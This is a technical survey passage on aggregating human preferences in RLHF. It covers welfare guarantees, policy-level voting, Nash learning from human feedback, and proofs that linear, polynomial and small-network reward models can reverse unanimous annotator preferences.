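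Under these assumptions, then, sharing parameters causes no loss on average, but it can still change the answers to individual prompts. Suppose brevity is the only feature and two prompts are equally common. The short answer is one unit briefer than the alternative at the first prompt and two units briefer at the second, and 60% of people always prefer brevity. If the developer asked a random person to decide each prompt, the short answer would appear 60% of the time at both. The linear model with the same impact has $\theta\approx0.24$ and gives the short answer 56% of the time at the first prompt and 62% at the second. It is about 4 points below 60% at the first and 2 points above at the second, and these differences cancel in the average because the second prompt's brevity gap is twice as large.

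Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in general that if training and deployment have the same distribution of queries, the model fitted by pooled RLHF has the same impact as a protocol that answers each query by picking a random annotator and following their choice. This extends the equation behind the Borda theorem, in which the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate. When annotators always choose the answer they prefer, pooled RLHF is also "unanimous" and strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

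A procedure is unanimous in this sense if it picks the best impact whenever everyone has exactly the same preference vector. If people agree at one prompt but disagree at others, the definition requires nothing, and a pooled linear model can reverse their unanimous preference at that prompt. Strategyproofness here applies to a model that answers with its fitted probabilities. In the necklace example, supporters of A who falsely ranked C above B left A's win rate unchanged and made C do better against B, which they didn't want. The lie helps them only if the developer then optimises the policy towards the top-scoring answer, as developers usually do.

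The framework can also limit how much anyone loses. The developer sets a floor for each person's average gain and maximises total welfare subject to the floors, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them. These floors can reduce total welfare, as the example of the five annotators shows. Suppose each prompt has its own feature and everyone values their preferred answer one unit more than the other. A model that always answers Y then maximises total welfare, but most people are worse off than with a coin toss, because annotators 4 and 5 gain 1/2 each while the other three lose 1/6 each. If the developer requires that nobody lose, the only solution is a coin toss at all three prompts.

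Wojtowicz and colleagues assume throughout that the features can express everyone's utility, so their theorem doesn't cover a model too simple to represent what people want.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the framework on four datasets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and, in Community Alignment, chatbot answers. For Community Alignment, they reduced the answers to 15 features and fitted a preference vector to each of 2,387 annotators. Pooled RLHF, welfare maximisation and a scheme that follows a randomly chosen person each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people. The gains and losses are calculated from the fitted vectors, not from annotators' reports of using the resulting model, and the researchers don't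 claim that 15 features are enough in practice. A floor protects a person's average welfare, so many good answers about gifts can offset a poor one about medication.

### Voting on whole policies

Adding up welfare requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Doubling one annotator's numbers can change which model is best, even though that annotator still ranks the models the same way. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this by having each person rank whole policies by expected total reward. The paper studies Markov decision processes, in which an action in one state affects which state comes next, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies form a polytope, and a person's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. The Borda count then picks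 the policy with the highest total of these shares.

Their preferred rule maximises the smallest share any person gets. They prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least $1/e$, meaning that each person likes it better than at least about 37% of all policies, and that no higher guarantee is possible in general. In a simulation, an inspector could check only one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Maximising total reward produced a Gini index of 0.44 (zero means everyone does equally well), while the preferred rule and the Borda count both produced about 0.02.

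Someone's ranking of policies doesn't show how good each policy is on a particular prompt, and a large difference in rank may reflect only a small difference in average reward. With thousands of unrelated prompts, almost all random policies give a person nearly the same average reward, so a policy can beat 90% of them and still be only slightly better than the typical one.

Pareto optimality, which Alamdari and colleagues also guarantee, is more informative. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. When each prompt is a state, each response is an action, and there are no follow-up messages, Pareto optimality of the whole policy implies unanimity at each prompt. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$ at a prompt that users might send, a Pareto-optimal policy never answers $y'$ there, because moving that probability to $y$ would make everyone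 better off. The approximate version ignores gains below a tolerance $\epsilon$, so it can miss failures on rare prompts. The implication of unanimity fails in longer conversations, and reasonably so, because everyone may dislike being asked a clarifying question but like the answer it leads to.

The argument also depends on being able to change one answer without changing the others. When prompts share parameters, changing the answer to one prompt may also change the answer to another and make someone worse off there. A policy can therefore be Pareto optimal among all the policies the network can represent and still give an answer that everyone dislikes.

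There is still a case for comparing whole policies, because comparing answers one prompt at a time can miss changes that would benefit everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on two prompts. Ana gains 3 if the model sides with her on the first and 1 if it does so on the second, while Ben gains 1 and 3. A model that sides with Ben on the first prompt and Ana on the second gives each of them 1. Changing only one answer would help one of them and hurt the other, but changing both would give each of them 3.

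### Win probability averaged over prompts

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, compare policies directly and drop the single score for each answer. They train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates $P_x(y\succ y')$, the probability that a random person prefers the first. One policy's win probability against another is the average over prompts and sampled responses,

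$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P_x(y\succ y')\big],$$

and the goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player submits a policy.

For a single prompt, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. As Halpern and colleagues explain, if one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always gives that answer. In the necklace example, it always gives A, the majority's favourite, whereas standard training puts B first. In Ana, Ben and Carla's cycle, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

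Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy represents divided populations better than a reward model does. In their example, three groups each care about only one pair of answers, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a policy optimised against a reward model always gives the same answer, and a slight change in the group sizes switches it to another answer. The Nash policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and these proportions change gradually as the group sizes change.

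There is also a welfare argument for using a maximal lottery rather than the Borda winner on a single prompt. Suppose people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness $\eta$. According to Halpern and colleagues, when $\eta$ is large, the best possible average utility is at most about $\eta/2$ times that of a maximal lottery, and no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller factor. For the Borda winner, the worst-case factor is at least about $\eta$.

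If the policy can answer each prompt independently, the guarantee about averages also holds at every prompt that $D$ sometimes draws. Suppose the policy lost to some distribution of answers at prompt $x$. An opponent could use that distribution at $x$ and copy the policy on every other prompt. It would win at $x$ and tie elsewhere, so it would win overall. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when it updates each prompt separately. The algorithm penalizes moving away from the starting model, so even an answer that everyone dislikes keeps some probability.

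With shared parameters, the opponent may be unable to change its answer at $x$ alone. In the earlier example, prompt P makes up 90% of traffic and prompt Q the other 10%. At P, 60% of people prefer the direct answer, and at Q everyone prefers the cautious one. If a model must treat both prompts alike, the direct model beats the cautious one with probability $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0=0.54$, the same 54% that the pooled loss produced. The direct model is therefore the Nash choice, and everyone at Q gets the answer they don't want. Similarly, in the example with five annotators, averaging win probabilities gives all Y a 60% chance of beating all X, because the average counts judgments on individual prompts rather than each person's vote between the two packages.

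For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the separate updates with gradient steps on one network, which the convergence proof doesn't cover. They tested this on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. Their best version beat a standard RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that the two methods used different learned preference models and that the comparison was not meant to show which method is better. A 60% average could come from a small advantage on every text or from large gains on most and losses on the rest.

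## A linear reward model that reverses a unanimous preference

In the example with prompts P and Q, everyone at Q got an answer they didn't want because the model's single parameter forced it to treat both prompts alike. Training can also override a unanimous preference when some setting of the model's parameters would satisfy it. Ge and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features.

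### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues call their setting linear social choice. Each response $y$ has a fixed embedding $\phi(y)$ in $d$ dimensions, and its score is the inner product $\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle$. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. This describes a reward model whose developer replaces the last layer of a pretrained language model with a new linear layer and trains only that layer. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the embedding as well, so the linear model is a convenient special case.

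Each annotator $i$ also has linear preferences, ranking responses by $\langle v_i,\phi(y)\rangle$ for some weight vector $v_i$. The developer doesn't know these vectors but sees every annotator's complete ranking. Linear preferences and complete rankings both make the reward model's task easier than it is in practice, since real annotators judge only a few pairs and their preferences may not be linear in any embedding. If unanimity fails even here, the cause can't be missing data or a model too simple to express people's views.

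In this setting, some linear reward always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, then $\langle v_i,\phi(y)-\phi(y')\rangle$ is positive for every $i$, so any single annotator's vector orders the pair correctly, as does any weighted average of the annotators' vectors.

Training doesn't necessarily find such a reward. Let $n(y\succ y')$ be the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The developer picks $\theta$ to minimise

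$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{y\neq y'}n(y\succ y')\;\ell\big(\langle\theta,\phi(y')\rangle-\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a nonnegative function of the rejected response's lead. The Bradley-Terry loss is the case $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^t)$. The theorem covers every $\ell$ that meets two conditions:

- Some lead must cost less than a tie, so $\inf_t\ell(t)<\ell(0)$. Otherwise the developer could set $\theta=0$, score everything equally and have nothing to gain from any other choice.
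- The function must be either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

Hinge loss, exponential loss and a squared error such as $(t+1)^2$ all qualify. For each such loss, there are embeddings and annotators for which every annotator prefers one response to another, but the fitted reward ranks the other response higher.

### The counterexample

The proof needs only two features and two kinds of annotator. For the necklace prompt, let the first feature be how firmly an answer recommends something and the second how much it explains. Suppose three in four annotators have the vector $(1,1)$, so they like both. The rest have $(-1,0)$, so they dislike being told what to buy and don't care about explanation. There are three answers at first, $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. The majority gives them 3, 2 and 0 points and ranks them $a,b,c$. The minority gives them −2, −1 and 0 and ranks them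 in the reverse order, so the annotators split three to one on every pair.

Because the splits are equal, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the three scores are evenly spaced. For $b$ to score halfway between $a$ and $c$, we need $\theta_1+\theta_2=\tfrac12(2\theta_1+\theta_2)$, which means $\theta_2=0$. The other weight, $\theta_1$, then satisfies $\sigma(\theta_1)+\sigma(2\theta_1)=2\cdot\tfrac34$, so $\theta_1\approx0.76$.

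The model gives explanation no weight, although three quarters of the annotators value it and the rest don't mind it. This happens because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. The majority puts $b$ two points above $c$ and $a$ only one point above $b$, but the developer sees the same three-to-one split for both.

Now add a near-copy of each answer that is less firm by a small $\varepsilon>0$. The copies of $a$ and $b$ are $a'=(2-\varepsilon,1)$ and $b'=(1-\varepsilon,1)$. The copy of $c$ is $c'=(-\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$, which also explains slightly more. Both kinds of annotator value $c'$ more than $c$ by $\varepsilon$ points, but with the weights $(0.76,0)$, $c'$ scores $0.76\varepsilon$ below $c$.

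The new answers also add comparisons, which could change the weights. At $\varepsilon=0$, each copy coincides with its original, so every comparison between different answers appears four times, and comparing an answer with its own copy adds a constant to the loss. Neither change moves the minimum, so by continuity it stays close to $(0.76,0)$ for small $\varepsilon$. The model ranks $c'$ below $c$ whenever $\theta_1>2\theta_2$. This inequality holds at $(0.76,0)$, so it still holds when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

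At $\varepsilon=0.01$, for instance, the minimum is at about $(0.74,0.02)$, and $c'$ scores about 0.007 below $c$. The two would score equally only if $\theta_1=2\theta_2$. Meeting that condition would raise the loss on the disputed pairs by about 0.02, averaged over annotators, but reduce the loss on the unanimous pair by less than 0.004.

The printed proof places $c'$ slightly differently from the version above and contains a mistake. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that one value of $\theta$ in the proof is wrong and that correcting it establishes the theorem. They don't name the value, but it is easy to find. The proof sets $c'=(-\varepsilon,\delta\varepsilon)$ with $\delta$ below 1 and claims that an annotator with the vector $(1,1)$ prefers $c'$ to $c$. That annotator gives $c'$ a score of $-(1-\delta)\varepsilon$,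 which is below zero, so the preference isn't unanimous. Replacing the vector with $(1,2/\delta)$ makes the score $\varepsilon$ and leaves the rest of the ranking as the proof needs it. For the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping $(1,1)$ and moving $c'$, as in the version above, also works.

The same reversal can occur between prompts, because the loss depends only on the differences between the embeddings of compared responses. Suppose the necklace prompt has only $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the watch-or-wallet prompt has two answers whose embeddings differ by $(-0.01,0.02)$. Everyone prefers the one that is less firm and explains more. If each annotator judges each pair once, the loss has its minimum at about $(0.69,0.12)$, and the preferred watch answer scores about 0.005 below the other because of the three-to-one split on the necklace prompt. If the developer collected three times as many comparisons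 on the watch pair, the model would rank the two answers correctly.

### One voter and a limit on length

Hollender and Kraiczy found the theorem counterintuitive and looked for the smallest case that shows what goes wrong. Their example has one voter, three responses and a requirement that $\theta$ have length 1. The voter's vector is $v=(\varepsilon,1)$, where $0<\varepsilon<1$. The responses are $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-\delta,\delta)$, where $\delta$ is small.

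Take $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$. The voter values $a$ at 0.5, $c$ at 0.05 and $b$ at 0, and so prefers $c$ to $b$. Among all weight vectors of length 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at about $(0.998,0.055)$, where $c$ scores about −0.094 and $b$ scores 0. The fitted model ranks $b$ above $c$, even though the voter's own direction would order all three responses correctly:

| Weights | Loss for $a$ over $b$ | Loss for $a$ over $c$ | Loss for $c$ over $b$ | Total |
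|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, (0.998, 0.055) | 0.314 | 0.289 | 0.741 | 1.344 |
| Voter's direction, (0.447, 0.894) | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.671 | 1.677 |

The embeddings of $b$ and $c$ are so close that no vector of length 1 can separate their scores by much. Ranking this pair correctly therefore reduces the loss only a little. The other two pairs differ mainly in the first coordinate, and the loss keeps falling as their margins grow, even after the order is correct. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length limit to a finite budget, which goes mostly to comparisons whose difference vectors are long or point in common directions.

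In this instance, the fitted model orders all three responses correctly once the permitted length exceeds about 4.3. With no limit on length, the developer could scale up the voter's own vector and bring the loss as close to zero as desired.

Ordinary training has no such explicit limit, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. When annotators split on a pair, the loss rises if the margin becomes large in either direction. With a three-to-one split, the average loss on the pair is about 0.56 at the best margin of $\ln 3$ and about 1.02 at a margin of 4. Each disputed pair limits how far $\theta$ can extend along that pair's difference vector. In the necklace example, the disputed pairs have difference vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, which span the plane, so $\theta$ can't grow far in any direction without raising the loss. If all the annotators had the vector $(1,1)$,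 there would be no such limit, and training would order every pair correctly.

Halpern and colleagues describe the conflict in similar terms. Training on each comparison favors both the right order and a wide margin. The developer can widen one margin without affecting unrelated ones if the scores are separate, but when the scores share weights, widening the margins on some pairs can put others in the wrong order.

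The failure also depends on the number of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy note that with three responses that don't lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any set of score differences. The Bradley-Terry loss then respects unanimity whenever it has a finite minimum, just as it does when each response has its own score. In two dimensions, the failure therefore requires at least four responses unless there is an explicit length limit. More generally, the developer can set every margin freely if the difference vectors of all the compared pairs are linearly independent. The difference vectors of a hundred thousand comparisons can't be linearly independent in an embedding with a few thousand dimensions.

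### Majority consistency and rules that use only majorities

The fitted model also violates pairwise majority consistency on the same six answers. Three quarters of the annotators share the ranking $a,a',b,b',c',c$, so a majority agrees with it on every pair. The vector $(1,1)$ produces this ranking, so the axiom requires it, but the fitted model puts $c$ above $c'$. Standard training with separate scores fails this axiom too but satisfies unanimity, while with linear rewards it can fail both on the same ballots.

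Some majority rankings can't be produced by any linear reward, so Ge and colleagues restrict the axiom to those that can. In one of their examples, three annotators have different favourites, with embeddings $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. All three annotators rank a compromise at $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ second, and they rank three further answers, whose embeddings are the negatives of the first three, last. The compromise beats every other answer by majority. But its score is $\tfrac14(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)$, and one of the other six answers always has a higher score, equal to the largest $|\theta_i|$. No linear reward can therefore rank the compromise first. The failure here comes from the model class, since linear rewards in general can't give the top score to an answer whose embedding lies in the middle of the others.

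One possible fix is to penalise the model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss that meets the first condition above. If some $\theta$ agrees with every majority, scaling it up brings the loss towards its lowest value, while any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong and has a higher loss.

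Unanimity still fails for every linear rule that depends only on which response wins each majority contest. The proof uses five annotators and places a compromise among eight other responses in four dimensions. The compromise again wins every majority contest, and again no linear reward can rank it first, so the rule must rank some other response above it. For each response the rule might rank above the compromise, there is a set of ballots with the same majority winners on which all five annotators prefer the compromise to that response. The rule gives the same ranking for all these sets of ballots because their majority winners are the same, so it reverses a unanimous preference on at least one of them.

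This is a problem for developers who reduce their data to majority labels. If each response has its own score, training on these labels produces the Copeland rule, which satisfies both axioms when rankings are complete. With a linear reward, the labels leave out information that any rule would need to guarantee that it respects unanimous preferences.

Non-convex losses can cause the same problem. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgments, counting each mistake once regardless of margin. It satisfies unanimity in ordinary elections, but Ge and colleagues show that it can violate unanimity when restricted to linear rankings. This happens because ranking the unanimous pair correctly can mean getting more of the other judgments wrong. They give a linear rule that satisfies both axioms, but it does so by imposing the unanimous preferences as constraints.

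### How much unanimity matters in practice

One objection to the axiom is that large groups almost never agree completely. If each annotator independently prefers the same response with probability 95%, ten annotators all agree about 60% of the time, but a hundred do so only about 0.6% of the time. If even one annotator clicks carelessly, the axiom no longer applies to that pair. Hollender and Kraiczy concede that complete agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows.

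Halpern and colleagues reply that unanimity is worth studying as a minimum standard. It is the strongest signal of consensus that people can give, and every standard voting rule respects it in the classical setting. The counterexample also supports a stronger reply, because the method can reverse nearly unanimous preferences too, and large groups do produce those. If only 99% of annotators prefer the second watch answer, the comparisons move the weights towards that answer slightly less than before, so the model still ranks it lower.

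Another answer is to treat a few written principles as the voters, as Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind. Unanimity is then common. Even three unrelated principles, each equally likely to favour either response, would agree on one pair in four. A violation is also harder to excuse, because the reward model would prefer a response that is less helpful and more toxic than the alternative, although the developer asked for the opposite on both counts. The original counterexample already applies, since it has just two kinds of voter with different weights.

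They also argue that linear preferences are more plausible for principles than for people. The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent some high-level concepts approximately as directions in their embeddings. If harmlessness is such a direction, a voter who ranks responses by it fits the theorem's assumptions. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and a developer would have to check whether it holds for each principle.

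The theorem establishes that reversals exist but doesn't bound their size, so a reversal may do little damage. In these examples, the two answers in the unanimous pair are nearly identical. A reward gap of 0.005 would hardly change a policy's behaviour. Even at $\beta=10$, it would raise the odds of the worse watch answer by only about 5%. Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, which applies only when everyone's preference exceeds some margin, could exempt such a pair. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and didn't measure how often training reverses unanimous preferences in real data.

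Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward reverses majority preferences, using ballots from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions at a time, embedded the resulting 2,000 question-statement pairs in 768 dimensions, and fitted one linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. It reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 23% of the other majority preferences in the ballots it was fitted to. Another linear reward, fitted with penalties for violating the axioms, reversed only 0.4% of the unanimous preferences, so most of those reversals were avoidable.

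These figures suggest that reversals occur outside constructed examples, but rarely. Five people can agree by chance, so some of the reversed pairs may not have been unanimous, or even lopsided, in a larger population. The embedding also came from a general-purpose sentence model and stayed fixed, whereas a developer who trains the whole network can change the embedding as well as the weights.

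## Whether larger networks or balanced data restore unanimity

If a linear reward model reverses unanimous preferences, a developer could try a more flexible model or a different set of comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy study both remedies while keeping ordinary training by loss minimisation. As in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, each voter ranks responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, but the reward model no longer has to be linear.

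### Polynomials of any fixed degree

A polynomial reward can include squares and products of features, so it could favour firm recommendations only up to a point. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every degree $d$, there are still voters and responses for which the best-fitting polynomial of degree at most $d$ reverses a unanimous preference. Two features and three voters are enough. The theorem covers every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at a tie, which includes the Bradley-Terry loss.

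The smallest case, with $d=1$, shows how the proof works. Two voters care only about how firm an answer is, and the third cares only about how much it explains. There are four responses:

| Response | Firmness | Explanation | Score with weights (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.88 |
| $b$ | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.52 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

The first two voters rank the four alternatives $a,b,c',c$, and the third ranks them $c',c,b,a$. All three prefer $c'$ to $c$, but the third voter disagrees with the first two on every other pair.

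Suppose that $c'$ is at the same position as $c$. Every comparison between different positions then splits two to one, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when $b$ scores about 0.52 and $a$ about 0.88 above $c$. Hollender and Kraiczy's construction places $a$ and $b$ so that only the weights (−1, −1) produce exactly these scores. The fitted model therefore penalises both firmness and explanation, although each voter likes one and is indifferent to the other. Moving $c'$ to (0.001, 0.001) changes the best weights only slightly, to about (−0.92, −0.94), so the model scores $c'$ about 0.002 below $c$.

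For higher degrees, the proof adds enough disputed responses that the extra flexibility doesn't help. It uses $d^2+d+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. All except $c$ and $c'$ lie on $d$ parallel lines, with $d+1$ on each, at positions where the weights (−1, −1) again give the ideal scores. Suppose another polynomial of degree $d$ gave the same scores. The difference between the two would be zero at $d+1$ points on each line, which is enough to make a polynomial of degree $d$ zero along the whole line. A polynomial of degree $d$ that is zero on all $d$ lines must be a constant multiple of the product of their equations. The difference is also zero at $c$, which lies on none of the lines, so it must be zero everywhere.

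The best polynomial is thus the same linear function as before. Moving $c'$ slightly away from $c$ can't change this function much, so the reversal remains. The reversal also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three voters share a ranking that puts $c'$ above $c$.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar theorem for small neural networks. With two input features, a network with one hidden layer of $d$ ReLU units computes

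$$f(x,y)=\beta+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\alpha_i\max(0,\;a_ix+b_iy+\eta_i).$$

Each unit contributes zero on one side of a line and a constant slope on the other, so the graph of $f$ is a surface made of flat pieces with at most $d$ folds. For every width $d\ge2$, there is a finite bound $W$ such that training can violate unanimity when all parameters are restricted to lie between $-W$ and $W$. Bounding the parameters guarantees that a best network exists. However, $W$ must be large enough to allow a particular surface with very steep parts, so the theorem doesn't cover networks whose weights the developer keeps small.

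The construction starts from a surface that uses all $d$ folds and gives the disputed responses their ideal scores. The folds are parallel, and each strip between them has a different slope. The lines of any network of width $d$ divide the plane into at most $q=1+d+\tfrac{d(d-1)}{2}$ regions. Each strip contains $3q$ responses, so in any optimal network, at least three responses from each strip lie on one flat piece. Their scores determine that piece because no three responses are on a line. Every optimal network must therefore reproduce all $d$ slopes, which leaves no fold to separate the near-copy from its original. Near that pair, the surface slopes downwards as either feature increases. The copy has slightly more of both features, so it scores lower even though every voter prefers it.

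The construction needs $3dq+3$ responses, and every voter compares every pair of them. A network of width 10 needs 1,683 responses. A network of width 100 has only 401 parameters but needs about 1.5 million responses, so each voter must compare more than a trillion pairs.

### Why this doesn't condemn every large model

Both theorems show that for every fixed model size, there is some dataset on which training fails. They don't establish the stronger claim that models of every size fail on the same dataset, which is false for complete comparisons of a finite set of responses with distinct embeddings. A polynomial of high enough degree, or a wide enough network with sufficiently large weights, can give each response its own score. Training then ranks the responses by Borda count, which respects unanimity.

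In the example with four responses, a quadratic reward is flexible enough to give each response any score. The best fit puts $c'$ about 1.14 above $c$, so the reversal disappears. But the two responses are only about 0.0014 apart, so the quadratic must rise by about 800 per unit of distance between them. It must also reverse a unanimous preference somewhere else. A quadratic's slope in each feature changes at a constant rate across the plane, so unless both slopes are constant, which would make the reward linear, at least one is negative in some region. In that region, an answer with a little more of that feature and a trace more of the other scores lower, although all three voters prefer it. The region may be far from any response a language model would write, but fitting the judged responses doesn't ensure this.

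A larger model can restore unanimity on the training set without restoring it for every prompt. Large reward models usually have far more parameters than training comparisons, so the theorems don't imply that a particular model will violate unanimity on its training data. The theorems also concern the exact minimum of the loss, which real training only approximates.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the impossibility extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a frozen embedding, and to transformers of any fixed architecture, again with suitable bounds on the parameters. The ReLU proof doesn't settle this because it depends on counting the folds of a single layer, and a deeper network can produce many more flat pieces with the same number of units. Even if the conjecture is true, the dataset would still be built to defeat a model whose size is already fixed.

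### Comparisons as directions

For the second remedy, Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and change the data. If two responses have embeddings $a$ and $b$, a voter with vector $v$ prefers $b$ whenever $\langle v,b-a\rangle>0$, so the voter's preference depends only on the direction of $b-a$. The voter therefore judges a necklace pair and a watch pair the same way if they share a direction, and the same holds for pairs with that direction on new prompts.

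This allows a definition of unanimity that covers unseen comparisons. The weights $\theta$ satisfy it if, for every direction $x$,

$$\langle v_i,x\rangle>0\ \text{for all voters } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\langle\theta,x\rangle>0.$$

This is the every-prompt reading of unanimity, provided that people's preferences really are linear in the embedding.

If all voters agree on at least one direction, standard results on convex cones give an equivalent condition: the weights $\theta$ must be a nonzero sum of the voters' vectors with no negative coefficients. This resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite to justify adding up individual utilities. Harsanyi showed that if society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

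The new definition is stricter than checking the pairs in a dataset, since correcting the reversals a developer notices doesn't ensure that there are no others. In the earlier counterexample, three quarters of the annotators had the vector $(1,1)$ for firmness and explanation and the rest had $(-1,0)$. Tripling the number of watch comparisons corrected the reversed watch pair and made the weights about (0.57, 0.34). These weights put firmness above explanation, which no sum of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ with nonnegative coefficients can do. As a result, on a new pair whose difference is $(-0.01,0.012)$, both kinds of annotator prefer the second answer but the model prefers the first.

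### Uniform directions and equal lengths

Hollender and Kraiczy then assume ideal data. Every voter judges comparisons in all directions, each direction is equally common, and every difference vector has length 1. The loss becomes an integral over the unit sphere $S^{d-1}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i\int_{x\in S^{d-1},\;\langle v_i,x\rangle\ge0}\ell\big(-\langle\theta,x\rangle\big)\,dx.$$

The best weights provably satisfy unanimity over all directions if at least two voters have different directions. The proof requires the loss to be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions.

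The proof relies on the data's rotational symmetry, which ensures that rotating $\theta$ closer to a voter's vector, without changing its length, always reduces that voter's loss. Suppose $\theta$ gets some unanimous direction $x$ wrong. Adding a suitable multiple of $x$ to $\theta$ and rescaling to the original length increases the inner product with every voter's vector. This reduces every voter's loss, so $\theta$ wasn't the minimum.

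For the Bradley-Terry loss, it is possible to say exactly which weights training finds. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\sum_i p_i\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}=g\big(\lVert\theta\rVert\big)\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

where $p_i$ is voter $i$'s share of the vote and $g$ rises from 0 towards 1 as $\theta$ gets longer. The left side is the average of the voters' vectors after scaling each to length 1, and $\theta$ points in the same direction. An average has no negative coefficients, so unanimity follows. The equation also explains why two voters must differ. If all of them point the same way, the average has length 1, which $g$ never reaches, and the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows.

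With ideal data, then, training amounts to averaging directions. In the firmness example, the average is

$$0.75\cdot(0.707,0.707)+0.25\cdot(-1,0)\approx(0.28,0.53).$$

The reward gives firmness about half as much weight as explanation. Scaling each vector to length 1 gives a person who cares intensely about everything no more influence than one who barely cares.

### When lengths depend on direction

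Uniform directions are not enough to restore unanimity if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this with lengths that follow an ellipse, so that vertical comparisons are slightly longer than horizontal ones. (They used GPT-6 to complete the proof and checked it themselves.) One voter has the vector $(1,1)$ and slightly more than half the votes, while the other voter's vector points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Because vertical comparisons are longer, a smaller weight on the vertical feature produces the same margin, so training shifts the reward towards the horizontal feature. If vertical comparisons are 10% longer, the fitted direction is close to $(0.97,0.93)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The two voters agree only on a narrow range of directions, nearly at right angles to both vectors, and this small shift reverses some of the preferences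 they share.

Variation in length is harmless if it follows the same distribution in every direction and for every voter. In practice, length probably depends on the kind of difference being compared. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The distances were smallest for reasoning, where a correct solution and a flawed one may differ by a single step, and much larger for safety and chat. Among pairs that the model ranked equally badly, those farther apart produced larger updates.

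Xie and colleagues address this by dividing each comparison's loss by the distance between its two embeddings, relative to a running average. They use a running average because distances drift as the embedding changes during training. They tested the method on two base models with two datasets of about 80,000 comparisons each. Accuracy improved across these settings, including gains of over 5% on the reasoning category, but they didn't measure unanimity.

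This adjustment also differs from the one the theorem requires. Hollender and Kraiczy scale the difference vector to length 1 before computing the loss, which changes the predicted margin. Xie and colleagues leave the margin unchanged and adjust only how much each comparison counts. A comparison with a longer difference vector still reaches a given margin with smaller weights, so the symmetry the theorem relies on is missing.

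Either form of scaling gives more influence to pairs of nearly identical responses. This helps when one response contains a decisive error, as in the coding examples that motivated Xie and colleagues, but it could do harm when annotators saw no real difference and clicked at random.

### The jump at one half

Balanced data don't restore pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this with two perpendicular voters. If a share $1-p$ of the votes has the vector $(1,0)$ and a share $p$ has $(0,1)$, the average under the Bradley-Terry loss is $(1-p,p)$. The majority axiom, extended to all directions, requires exactly $(1,0)$ whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p=0.49$, the fitted direction is about 44 degrees from $(1,0)$.

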